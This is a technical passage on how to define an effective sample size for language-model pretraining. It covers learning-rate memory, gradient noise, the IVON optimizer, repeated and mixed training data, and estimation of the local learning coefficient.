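After t observations, the filter's inverse covariance is t + 1 times the average Fisher information, as it would be for a Bayesian learner with n = t and a prior that counts as one observation. With a learning rate of 1/(t + t₀), the prior counts as t₀ observations.

The theorem covers models that predict probabilities for a set of classes, so it applies to next-token prediction. It requires the optimizer to update its estimate of the Fisher matrix before the weights and at the same rate. The filter gives the exact posterior only for linear models with Gaussian noise. Ollivier adds that a rate of 1/t is far from optimal when training starts far from the best weights, as pretraining does.

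### How much a constant learning rate remembers

Many pretraining runs lower the learning rate gradually after a short warmup, but some, such as Instella-MoE's, hold it constant for most of their steps. Ollivier shows that natural gradient with a constant rate η is a Kalman filter with fading memory. Before each new observation, which can be a whole batch, the filter multiplies the log-likelihood of all earlier ones by 1 − η. With η = 0.001, a batch from 1,000 steps ago has 37% of the newest batch's weight, and one from 10,000 steps ago has 0.005%.

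One way to measure this memory is to add up the weights. If the newest batch has weight 1, the total is

1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + … = 1/η,

or 1,000 batches for η = 0.001. This total weight measures how strongly the remembered data constrain the model, so it sets the resolution and the weight of the evidence relative to a prior. In Ollivier's correspondence, the learning rate is always the reciprocal of the total weight, even when the rate changes during the run.

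To find the random error, we need to know how much the estimate would vary if we repeated the run on fresh data. A constant rate gives the batch from k steps ago a share of η(1 − η)^k in the estimate. If single batches have variance σ², the estimate has variance σ² times the sum of the squared shares, which is σ²·η/(2 − η). A plain average of n batches has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = (2 − η)/η ≈ 2/η,

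which is 2,000 batches for η = 0.001. This variance-based count is larger than the total weight because a batch with weight ½ adds half as much to the total as the newest batch does but only a quarter as much noise.

The filter's covariance is therefore twice the scatter of its estimate if the best weights stay fixed. But a filter with fading memory behaves as if the best weights drift by a small random amount before each observation. If they really drifted at that rate, the error of the estimate would match the filter's covariance, and 1/η would be the right count for the random error too. *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (Ollivier, 2019) extends the theorem to hidden quantities that change over time. There too, the learning rate is 1/t without drift and larger with it. The equivalence holds only if the drift's covariance is proportional to the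 filter's uncertainty.

Fading memory also erases the prior. After t steps at a constant rate, the prior has (1 − η)^t of its original weight. At η = 0.001, the 940,000 steps of the example run would reduce that weight by a factor of about e⁹⁴⁰. Ollivier restores the prior by adding a pull toward its center at every step and a matching term in the Fisher matrix. For neural networks, the pull is a form of weight decay. To make the prior count as much as one batch, the pull needs a strength of η relative to the batch's gradient. A Bayesian learner with n = 1/η batches would weigh its prior in the same proportion.

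### The same number from gradient noise

We can reach the variance-based count without mentioning memory. Consider one direction in weight space, in which the loss per token has curvature h and the weights are at distance x from their best value. If the model is correct, the gradient on a single token has variance h, as in the chapter on tokens and sequences. The gradient on a batch of B tokens is then h·x plus noise with variance h/B. Natural gradient divides it by h, so the update is

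x ← (1 − η)·x − η·(noise/h).

Each step shrinks the variance of x by a factor of (1 − η)² and adds η²/(B·h) of new variance. These two effects balance when the variance of x is

η/((2 − η)·B·h) ≈ η/(2Bh).

A Bayesian posterior based on n tokens has variance 1/(n·h) in this direction. The spreads are equal when

n = 2B/η.

This equals 2/η batches of B tokens. The curvature h cancels, so the same n applies in every direction.

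In the example run, a batch has 16 million tokens. With η = 0.001, n is about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 15 trillion that the run processes, and log n falls from 30.3 to 24.2. The width of a posterior depends on n and β only through their product, so we could also describe this spread as that of a posterior on all 15 trillion tokens at an inverse temperature of about 0.002. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size doubles n, which is why physicists treat the ratio η/B as the temperature of SGD.

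The formula assumes that gradients on different tokens are uncorrelated. In the earlier example of a crude model that gives the word "court" a fixed probability, correlation within documents makes the gradient variance 11 times larger, so the matching n would be about 2.9 billion tokens. To get n from the noise in a real run, we would measure the gradient variance, which would already include the effect of such correlations.

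However, a constant n can't represent training time. With η = 0.001, the memory is more than 99% full after 5,000 steps, and n stays at 32 billion from then on. We wouldn't expect a Bayesian learner to move to more complex solutions if n is fixed, but the loss of a pretraining run keeps falling for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### The effect of learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate lengthens the memory and changes the two counts by different amounts. Suppose the example run uses natural gradient at a rate of 0.001 and decays the rate linearly over its last 94,000 steps. The variance-based counts in the table come from applying the variance update above at each step of the decay.

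| Learning rate at the end of the run | Total weight in batches | Variance-based count in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no decay) | 1,000 (16 billion tokens) | 2,000 (32 billion tokens) |
| 0.0001 (decay to a tenth) | 10,000 (160 billion tokens) | 14,600 (234 billion tokens) |
| 0 (decay to zero) | No limit | 21,900 (350 billion tokens) |
| 1/t throughout the run | 940,000 (15 trillion tokens) | 940,000 (15 trillion tokens) |

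The total weight equals 1/η at every step. The variance adjusts more slowly because noise from the earlier, larger steps takes time to fade. After the learning rate decays to a tenth of its peak, the variance-based count is still 27% below the 20,000 batches it would reach if the rate stayed at 0.0001.

When the learning rate falls to zero, the total weight no longer works as a sample size. If 1/η grows by more than one per step, Ollivier's formula gives a discount factor above 1, so the filter weights old batches more heavily than new ones. The filter's covariance then shrinks toward zero, even though the run has seen only a finite amount of data. The variance-based count stays finite, at about 2.26·√(T/η₀) batches for a linear decay from an initial rate η₀ to zero over T steps.

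None of these decay schedules comes close to using all 15 trillion tokens equally. Ollivier mentions averaging the weights along the training path as an alternative. If the rate stayed at 0.001 and we averaged the weights over the last 94,000 steps, the random error would match that of about 94,000 batches, or 1.5 trillion tokens. This works only if the path is already fluctuating around the best weights, because otherwise the average includes weights from before the run reached that point.

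### Plain SGD and Adam

Plain SGD doesn't divide the gradient by the curvature. Its update in a direction of curvature h is

x ← (1 − ηh)·x − η·noise,

and the variance of x settles at about η/(2B). This is the same in every direction, whereas a Bayesian posterior is narrower in steep directions than in flat ones. The n that would match it is

n = 2B/(ηh),

so every curvature has its own n. The table shows this for the example run's batch size and a learning rate of 0.1.

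| Curvature h | Steps to shrink the distance to 37% | Distance left after 940,000 steps | Matching n in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 320 million |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0% | 32 billion |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.008% | 3.2 trillion |
| 0.000001 | 10 million | 91% | 320 trillion |

The last n is more than 20 times the number of tokens in the run because the formula assumes an equilibrium that this direction hasn't reached. In every row, the matching n is twice the number of tokens the run processes while the distance to the best value shrinks to 37%. A direction whose n is far above the number of tokens seen is therefore still moving toward its best value.

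If the gradient noise had the same variance s/B in every direction, SGD with learning rate η and batch size B would settle into a distribution over the weights proportional to exp(−2B·L(w)/(ηs)), and the effective sample size n would be 2B/(ηs). But in a correct model, the noise is proportional to the curvature, so n differs between directions with different curvature.

Frontier models usually train with Adam or a close relative, and Adam's learning rate is not the η in these formulas. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the square root of its recent mean square, which is about √(h/B) when noise dominates the gradient. In a direction of curvature h, Adam with learning rate η then behaves like natural gradient with a rate of η·√(hB), so n is 2·√(B/h)/η. This estimate is rough because it treats each weight as a separate direction. With Instella-MoE's peak rate of 0.0004 and the example run's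 batch size, it gives 2 billion tokens for a curvature of 0.0001 and 20 billion for a curvature of 0.000001. Putting 0.0004 straight into 2B/η would give 80 billion, which is not a meaningful sample size.

### SGD's steady state in a singular model

All these calculations assume that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, but neural networks also have many flat directions. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) aims to cover this case. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material such as soil, with regions of low-loss weights as the pores.

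Two numbers describe the material. One is the LLC. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, which describes how fast the diffusing weights spread through the low-loss region. Under their assumptions, the weights in a region settle into the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−γ·L(w)/D).

Here γ is the strength of the gradient's pull, L(w) is the average loss on the data, and D is the strength of the diffusion. A Bayesian posterior contains exp(−n·L_n(w)), so γ/D takes the place of n. This makes SGD's distribution a tempered posterior, meaning one at a different inverse temperature. Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive

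D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale at which we look at the weights. The temperature therefore differs between regions with different LLCs, and SGD can favor a region more than the posterior does because it can't easily reach the others. The learning rate and batch size don't appear in this formula, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe it as a scaling law, not an exact relation. So it can't tell us how many tokens a run is worth.

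They assume large batches, a small learning rate, a roughly constant LLC within the region, a steady state, and equally strong diffusion in all directions. The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Their appendix starts from noise proportional to the curvature and shows that the noise matrix gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity if the learning rate is small enough or the batch large enough. That happens because the whole matrix shrinks to zero. The ratios between directions stay the same, and SGD has no single n because of these ratios.

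To test the link to the posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks with SGD on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. They approximated the Bayesian posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds deliberate noise to gradient steps, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD preferred one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After they corrected for the temperature with ξ = 0.5, the cluster shares under SGD and the posterior nearly matched, with a divergence of 0.009. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit SGD's results. They also state that a small LLC means faster diffusion. Their formula implies this for ξ above 1, but for ξ below 1, including the 0.5 used here, it implies slower diffusion.

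They also tracked how far the weights of larger models move late in training, including three language models with 1 to 33 million parameters trained on simple stories. The theory predicts that the distance grows with the number of steps as t^(d_s/2λ), with d_s no larger than λ. Power laws fitted the language models well, with an R² of 0.98 and exponents of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49. However, they calculated d_s from the fitted exponent and the measured LLC (λ), so the LLC cancels out of the inequality, leaving only the condition that the exponent is at most ½, the value for an ordinary random walk. The experiment supports slow diffusion but doesn't test whether the LLC controls it.

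### Whether a single pass reaches a steady state

Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave open how long SGD takes to reach a steady state. For their language models, they started from weights that had already converged and continued training on the original data. The distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power of time, whereas at equilibrium in a bounded region it would eventually level off. So even these models had probably not reached a full steady state.

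In a single pass, steep directions can reach equilibrium while flat ones don't. With the rates in the SGD table, a direction of curvature 1 settles within a few dozen steps and then follows any slow change in the rest of the weights. This would explain why the loss dropped sharply when Vyas and colleagues increased GPT-2's batch size partway through training, since the noise in steep directions would quickly settle at a lower level.

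It also fits the drop in loss when a run decays its learning rate. At equilibrium, natural gradient's noise adds η/(4B) to the loss in each direction, so lowering the rate removes part of the loss. But if all the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model fluctuated like this at η = 0.001, the noise in the example run would add about 1.6 nats per token, nearly as much as Instella-MoE's entire final loss of about 1.7. At that rate, most directions of a large model would have to be flat or far from equilibrium.

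The flat directions matter most for singular learning theory, because they determine how far λ falls below half the parameter count. A Bayesian posterior spreads out over them, and the volume it fills gives the λ log n term. An optimizer has almost no gradient to follow there. If the model is correct, a direction with zero curvature also has no gradient noise, so SGD doesn't spread along it. We can therefore use 2B/η or 2B/(ηh) as the sample size for fluctuations in steep directions, but using either value in λ log n would require an equilibrium over the flat directions, which a single pass is too short to reach.

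*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites the approximation of SGD by a tempered posterior as a reason to study trained networks with Bayesian tools. But it uses singular learning theory only to rank solutions on a fixed data set, and it explicitly avoids treating training time as the sample size.

### An optimizer that needs a sample size

Most optimizers have no setting for n, so we have to infer it. IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, requires the user to supply it. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, developed it to train a Gaussian distribution over the weights at about the same cost as Adam. It minimizes

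κ · (average loss under the distribution) + (divergence of the distribution from the prior).

This has the same form as the free energy in the first chapter, with κ in place of n. Shen and colleagues call κ the effective sample size.

At each step, IVON draws weights from the Gaussian and computes the gradient there. It divides the gradient by a running estimate of the curvature, moves the center of the Gaussian, and sets the standard deviation of each weight to

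σ = 1/√(κ·(h + δ)),

where h is the estimated curvature for that weight and δ is the weight decay. For weights with a curvature well above δ, the variance is 1/(κh), the same as in a posterior based on κ observations. The width of the distribution therefore depends on κ instead of the learning rate and the batch size. Batch noise still makes the center fluctuate, but this fades as the learning rate decays.

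Shen and colleagues used IVON to train GPT-2 models from scratch on about 49.2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public corpus of web pages. IVON's loss on held-out text was lower than that of AdamW, a common version of Adam, by about 0.01 nats per token for the model with 125 million parameters and 0.03 for the one with 773 million. For the smallest model, the two runs used the same data and batch size, but the initial learning rate was 0.3 for IVON and 0.0006 for AdamW. With these rates, 2B/η would give AdamW a sample size 500 times IVON's, although the two runs had nearly the same result.

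Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, repeated the run with 125 million parameters and reported κ = 10 billion. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so the run went through it five to six times. κ is therefore close to the number of tokens in the dataset and about a fifth of the number processed.

That agrees with Shen and colleagues' general advice to start with the size of the training set. For ImageNet, they set κ to exactly that, 1,281,167 images. For GPT-2, they list several settings that they chose by a grid search on a smaller model, but κ isn't among them. Daheim and colleagues list κ as 10 billion without deriving it. They note that κ can differ from the number of examples when the effective number isn't clear, such as in language model training. The 10 billion is most likely the corpus size, rounded.

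Daheim and colleagues' other choices of κ look more like tuning. They set κ to 500,000 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. When they continued training GPT-2 on a billion tokens from another corpus, they raised κ to 30 billion, which matches neither the new data nor the old and new data combined. They found IVON less stable at high learning rates in that experiment, and a larger κ reduces the noise in the weights. Shen and colleagues found that a larger κ could stabilize short training runs on small data sets.

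By a rough calculation, the noise in a single GPT-2 weight adds at most 1/(2κ) to the loss, so the noise in all 125 million weights adds at most 0.006 nats per token when κ is 10 billion. Raising κ to 49.2 billion, the number of tokens processed, would lower this limit to about 0.001. The difference of 0.005 nats is about half of IVON's advantage over AdamW, so a successful run is weak evidence for either value of n.

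Much smaller values of κ would be easier to rule out. OpenWebText has about 8.8 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. If we used that number for κ and kept the loss per token, the limit would rise to about 7 nats, more than twice the model's loss of about 2.9. The actual increase in loss could be far below the limit if most weights have almost no curvature, but Shen and colleagues warn that too small a κ can make training unstable.

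## Repeated data and a changing data mixture

The GPT-2 runs with IVON went through their corpus five to six times, so the number of tokens processed was about five times the number of distinct tokens. For large pretraining runs, people usually treat the two counts as equal. Few developers publish enough to check this, but the team behind Soofi S, an open German and English model with 31.6 billion parameters, lists every data source and the planned number of passes through each.

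### How often a run sees each token

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose first phase of training drew on a pool of 23.05 trillion tokens. The table shows part of the paper's breakdown of this pool by source.

| Source | Distinct tokens | Planned passes | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality web text | 4.28 trillion | 0 | 0 |
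| Synthetic text based on medium-high-quality web pages | 2.12 trillion | 1 | 2.12 trillion |
| High-quality web text (one of three releases) | 614 billion | 3 | 1.84 trillion |
| Specialized synthetic text on science and reasoning | 271 billion | 5 | 1.35 trillion |
| Code in the form of instructions and answers | 58.5 billion | 6 | 351 billion |
| Top tenth of a German web crawl | 60.9 billion | 8.4 | 512 billion |

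Only about a quarter of the pool's tokens came from single-pass sources. The pool has 12.1 trillion distinct tokens, which appear 1.9 times each on average. These counts are approximate because the data sets' public descriptions use different tokenizers. The run stopped after 20 trillion tokens, so the actual numbers of passes were a little lower. The second phase reused some of the same sources, including the code instructions, which got two more passes for a planned total of eight.

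Other open models came closer to a single pass. *Olmo 3* (2025) defines pretraining as one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens, and training of the larger of its two models stopped at 5.5 trillion. But the 100 billion tokens of the next stage included some of the best pretraining data. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives one pass for the two smallest, 1.2 for the next and 1.5 for the largest. So developers use ordinary web text roughly once but repeat the data they value most.

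Even sources that a model reads only once contain copies. Developers usually look for near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares short signatures of documents' overlapping word sequences. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a corpus of 3.2 billion documents that had already been deduplicated in 100 separate parts. A MinHash pass over the whole corpus would still have removed 85% of the documents. The earlier deduplication defined duplicates differently from MinHash, and the remaining copies did not seem to hurt the trained models.

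Developers handle copies differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates both within sources and across the whole mixture, which the developers accepted would also remove some documents that weren't duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers kept one document from each cluster of near-copies, then used the duplicate counts to decide which documents to repeat.

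Whether two documents count as copies also depends on the model's size. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact copies as models grow. Two documents produce similar gradients in small models when they share words, and in larger models when they share meaning. Soofi S's pool contains many rephrased and translated versions of other documents, so even 12.1 trillion is probably an overestimate of the independent evidence available to a large model.

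### What a second pass adds in Bayesian terms

A Bayesian learner that treats a second pass through n tokens as new data raises its inverse temperature β from 1 to 2, but its random error is still that of n tokens. A learner that recognized the copy would not update at all, because it could predict every repeated token with certainty.

We can work out what the repeats are worth in a regular model with d parameters that contains the true distribution. The center of the posterior scatters around the best weights because the sample is finite, and a single draw from the posterior scatters around that center. The draw's expected excess loss is

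(d/2n)·(1 + 1/β).

The first part comes from the finite sample, so repeats cannot reduce it. With R passes, β equals R, and the excess loss is the same as that of a single pass over 2R/(R + 1) times as many fresh tokens. On average, each repeated token is therefore worth 1/(R + 1) of a fresh one, or a third in a second pass. If the learner averages its predictions over the posterior, its excess loss is d/(2n) to leading order for any β, so repeats do not reduce it at that order.

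### The measured value of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the same quantity in language models with 23 to 361 million parameters. They trained each model for 1 to 16 passes through web text, then asked how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss in a single pass.

| Passes | Value in the Bayesian calculation | Measured, 5 training tokens per parameter | Measured, 300 training tokens per parameter |
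|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.11 | zero or below | about 0.65 |

At first, repeats help these models far more than they would help the Bayesian learner. This is probably because, as in linear regression with reused data, a single pass gives the optimizer too little training time to use all the information in the data. So a second pass adds almost a full pass of training time, although it adds no new samples.

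The value later falls below one half, at what Chai and Xiong call the critical epoch count. This count is about four to five passes for up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten for 300, and it hardly depends on model size. Their fitted formula for it is 2.7·(tokens per parameter)^0.24. With a model of 100 billion parameters, the example run has 150 tokens per parameter, so the formula would put the critical count near nine, but this is a long extrapolation from models of at most 361 million parameters.

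The older way to discount repeats turns them directly into an effective token count. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that a few passes cost almost nothing compared with fresh data, and proposed what Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write as

effective tokens = U·(1 + r·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes and r is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost fully, later ones count less, and the total never exceeds U·(1 + r). This looks like a ready-made n, but it can't be below U, so it can't describe a model that gets worse with repetition. Among Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a single-pass run on the same data for comparison, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

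Lovelace and colleagues instead count every token as fresh and add a separate penalty proportional to (R − 1)·N/U, where N is the number of parameters. Chai and Xiong's measurements fit a similar rule. Compared with fresh data, repetition raises loss by 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the same ratio with embeddings counted in N. Repeating a fixed corpus therefore hurts larger models more. With a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

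For the German web text in Soofi S, z is 7.4 × 31.6/60.9, or 3.8. Repetition would raise the loss by 0.09 bits per byte if the whole corpus were like this source, but the source makes up only 2.2% of the pool. Scaling by that share gives an increase of 0.002, and Chai and Xiong find that such scaling overstates the effect of partial repetition about fourfold. If their fits carry over to a model this much larger, even eight passes through a small source barely affect the overall loss.

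Repeating a small part of the data many times can do more damage. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied only how many distinct documents filled that 10%. The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. This was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times for a model with 34 million parameters, and about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times for a model with 344 million parameters.

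In its worst case, the larger model did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have saved 10% of the compute and probably raised the loss much less than including them did, so these repeats hurt the model. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in linear regression with duplicated examples when the model was given only some of the relevant inputs. They suggest that the peak reflects a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and generalizing, and isn't specific to transformers.

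The order of the repeats also matters, although it would not change a Bayesian posterior. When Chai and Xiong replayed each block of data many times in a row before moving on, the loss on new text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spaced the passes out. Reshuffling the blocks within each pass changed that loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Replaying also nearly closed the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text. Both effects of replaying would follow if the optimizer had mostly forgotten the earlier blocks by the end of the run.

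### Regularization and the fresh-token equivalent

Chai and Xiong trained all their models without weight decay, which makes repetition look more harmful than it has to be. Lovelace and colleagues found that, in models with up to a billion parameters, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty coefficient by about 70%.

In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained on a corpus of only 200 million tokens. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. A Bayesian learner would also regularize more on a small corpus, because the weight of a fixed prior relative to the average loss per token is proportional to 1/n. Kim and colleagues estimate that with strong weight decay, infinitely large models would match an ordinary recipe trained on 2.29 times as much data. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models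 raises the estimate to 5.17 times. They trained five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which together reached 3.75 times.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a smaller gain from another regularizer, an extra loss for predicting the next token when some of the input is hidden. Adding it had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much distinct data. The same 200 million tokens can therefore be equivalent to 200 million or a billion fresh tokens, so a fresh-token equivalent depends on the training method as well as the data.

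### The loss as a sum over sources

Now suppose that every token is new but the mixture of sources changes during the run. If source s supplies n_s tokens with an average loss of L_s(w), the total loss is

n·L_n(w) = Σ n_s·L_s(w) = n · Σ (n_s/n)·L_s(w).

The posterior depends on the data only through this total, so the order of the data doesn't matter. The posterior's optimum is therefore the best setting for the average mixture, in which each source has the share n_s/n. Soofi S trained on 20 trillion tokens in its first phase, of which 7.2% were German, and on 6.58 trillion in its second, of which 15.3% were German. The average German share was therefore 9.2%. A Bayesian learner would fit a mixture with 9.2% German, while an optimizer influenced only by its most recent batches would fit one with 15.3%.

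The two mixtures have different optimal weights only if the best value of some weight differs between sources. For example, the crude model gives the word "court" the same probability everywhere. If the word makes up 0.1% of web text and 1% of a legal source that supplies 5% of the tokens, the best probability for the average mixture is 0.145%. A model that detects legal text from its context can use 0.1% for web text and 1% for legal text, so the proportions of the mixture matter much less.

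### The last 5% of a run

Some developers switch data sources near the end of pretraining. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two Metis-1.6 models trained on 805 billion tokens, the last 5.0% of which were curated technical prose, formal proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation.

If the last 5% of the example run (750 billion tokens, or 47,000 of the 940,000 steps) all comes from a second source, a Bayesian learner gives that source 5% of the weight. An optimizer's weighting depends on how quickly the influence of earlier batches decays, which for plain SGD varies with the curvature of the loss, as the last chapter showed. The table gives the second source's share of the data's total influence on the model's final weights. The first column is the number of steps it takes, at the initial learning rate, for a batch's influence to fall to 37% of its original value.

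| Memory in steps | Share of the second source, constant learning rate | Share if the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 21% |
| 10 million | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Equal counting | 5% | 5% |

In steep directions, with a memory of 10,000 steps or less, the final weights reflect almost only the second source, although 95% of the tokens came from the first. In very flat directions, tokens from the two sources count almost equally. If the learning rate decays during the switch, the second source's tokens count for less than the first's in these directions, because the steps are smaller. So the finished model has fitted no single mixture, and no single n_s/n describes the second source's influence.

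Some evidence from real runs fits this picture. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and then again on the best trillion of them. Average benchmark scores had stagnated by the end of the first stage and rose again when the second began. A third stage of 865 billion tokens, with many long documents, lowered them slightly, which the developers attribute to the change in the data. They compensated by merging four saved copies of the model from different points in training. If merging works like averaging weights along the training path, it lengthens the optimizer's memory. But other parts of training changed along with the data, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the effect was due to forgetting.

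The loss curve has the same problem. Soofi S's loss dropped sharply when the second phase began. Droste and colleagues attribute the drop to the new data, but the learning rate began to decay at the same time.

### Learning coefficients under distribution shift

Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) gives the excess loss of a Bayesian learner with n training samples as λ/n. This applies to new data from the training distribution, but after a change of mixture we often want the loss on one particular source.

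Under covariate shift, two sources contain different contexts but agree on the probabilities of the next token in any given context. Suppose the model can reproduce these probabilities exactly, and no context is more than M times as common in the test text as in the training text. Then, for any setting of the weights, the excess loss on the test text is at most M times the excess loss on the training distribution. A Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on the test text is therefore at most about M·λ/n. If the ratio of frequencies is also bounded below by a positive number, the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks at the same rate under both distributions, so λ is the same for both.

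Suppose a model has d₁ parameters for web contexts and d₂ separate parameters for legal contexts, and is trained on 95% web text and 5% legal text. Its excess loss on the training mixture is (d₁ + d₂)/(2n), which is λ/n. Its excess loss on legal text alone is d₂/(2 × 0.05n), because only 5% of the tokens are used to fit the d₂ legal parameters. Here M is 20, and the bound of 20λ/n is too high by a factor of (d₁ + d₂)/d₂.

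*Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Keisuke Yamazaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) proves an upper bound on a Bayesian learner's loss when the two distributions differ. It also shows that lower-order terms, which can be ignored when the distributions match, become important when they don't. This is the closest result in singular learning theory to a changing mixture, but it assumes that the n training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that only the test distribution differs. It can describe a finished model's loss on a source that was rare in training, but it doesn't cover training data that change partway through the run, or a learner that forgets.

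### A separate n for each source

In the legal example, the excess loss on legal text is d₂/(2n₂), where n₂ = 0.05n is the number of legal tokens. This suggests giving each source, or each skill a source teaches, its own sample size, much as Bayarri and colleagues give each parameter its own effective sample size.

The main benefit of n_s is that it doesn't change when developers add unrelated text. Suppose a solution improves the loss on formal proofs by one millionth of a nat per token and doesn't affect other text. With 750 billion tokens of proofs, the evidence for it is 750,000 nats, regardless of how much web text is in the run. If n instead counts every token in the run, the average advantage per token is 0.00000075 nats in a run of one trillion tokens and 0.00000005 in a run of 15 trillion. The product of n and this advantage is still 750,000 nats, but both factors change with the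 mixture.

Separate counts also handle repeated data better, because one source may need several passes while another needs less than one. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* that this matters when developers choose a mixture. They combined WikiText, a collection of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, with abundant web text, and searched for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on new WikiText articles. Small trial runs were misleading because they repeated WikiText less often than the full run would. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share of web text by 0.85. When they also cut WikiText to a sixteenth to match the number of repeats, the error was 0.10. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching the repeats in this one trial increased the error from 0.25 to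 0.55.

A source then needs at least two counts. The German web text in Soofi S has 60.9 billion distinct tokens, which limit the random error, and about 512 billion planned training tokens, counting repeats, which determine how much the model trains on that text.

With separate sample sizes, λ does not generally divide neatly among the sources. If each source depends on its own weights and the prior treats these weights as independent, the integral in the free energy splits into a product, and the penalties add up to Σ λ_s log n_s. But if two sources both have excess loss w² in the weight w, each loss has a learning coefficient of ½, and so does the sum of the two losses, because both depend on the same weight.

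Language models share most of their weights among sources, since web pages, proofs and legal documents all need spelling and grammar. Suppose ten sources with 1.5 trillion tokens each all constrain the same million weights in a regular model. The ten separate penalties add up to 140 million nats, but the joint penalty for all 15 trillion tokens is about 15 million.

When the best value of a weight differs between sources, training reaches a compromise that isn't a minimum of any source's loss, and the learning coefficient of a single source isn't strictly defined there. Even when the same weights are best for every source, we have to decide how to divide the shared weights' contribution to the total λ. If we assign each source only what it adds to the total, the source we add first gets the whole contribution of the shared weights and the later ones get none of it.

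## The sample size used when complexity is measured in trained models

Researchers who measure the local learning coefficient of a trained network can't leave the sample size unspecified, because they have to choose a value for the product nβ. The values they choose are far below any count of the training data.

### How the estimator works

The standard procedure, which Lau and colleagues introduced, starts from the trained weights w*. A sampler draws many other weight settings from the distribution

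p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

The first term in the exponent is the posterior at inverse temperature β. The second keeps the draws close to w*, and γ sets how strongly. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

A larger nβ keeps the draws closer to the optimum, and multiplying their average excess loss by nβ compensates for that. If the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the optimum grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of a draw is λ/(nβ), so the estimate is λ for any nβ. For example, the model in the first chapter with ten weights and eight squares has λ = 4. Its draws have an average excess loss of 0.04 nats at nβ = 100 and 0.004 nats at nβ = 1,000, and both give an estimate of 4.

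In large networks, the sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes a gradient on a small batch, multiplies it by nβ, moves the weights downhill, pulls them back toward w* and adds random noise.

Watanabe's theory sets the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. The posterior average of n·L_n(w) at inverse temperature β is about n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β, so this choice gives n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n, the two leading terms of the free energy. A single average then replaces an integral over all the weights. Lau and colleagues used the same β for the LLC, which makes nβ equal to n/log n.

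The table applies this rule to the example run. The last column converts each value to the nβ that would multiply a loss per token.

| Unit of observation | n | n/log n | Equivalent nβ for a loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 15 trillion | 494 billion | 494 billion |
| Sequence | 1.83 billion | 86 million | 703 billion |
| Optimizer step | 940,000 | 68,000 | 1.1 trillion |

Because of the conversion, the unit matters little here. Any of the three puts nβ in the hundreds of billions or above.

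### The values in use

For their language model with 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with m, the number of sequences in each sampling batch. They used m = 100, the most that fit in memory, so nβ was 100/log 100, or about 22.

The loss in their estimator is averaged per token, though, while m counts sequences, so an nβ of 22 gives the data the weight of 22 tokens. Multiplying by the 1,023 predictions in each sequence would have given about 22,000. Hoogland and colleagues treat nβ as a setting to tune, so this isn't a mistake in their procedure, but 22 isn't a count of data.

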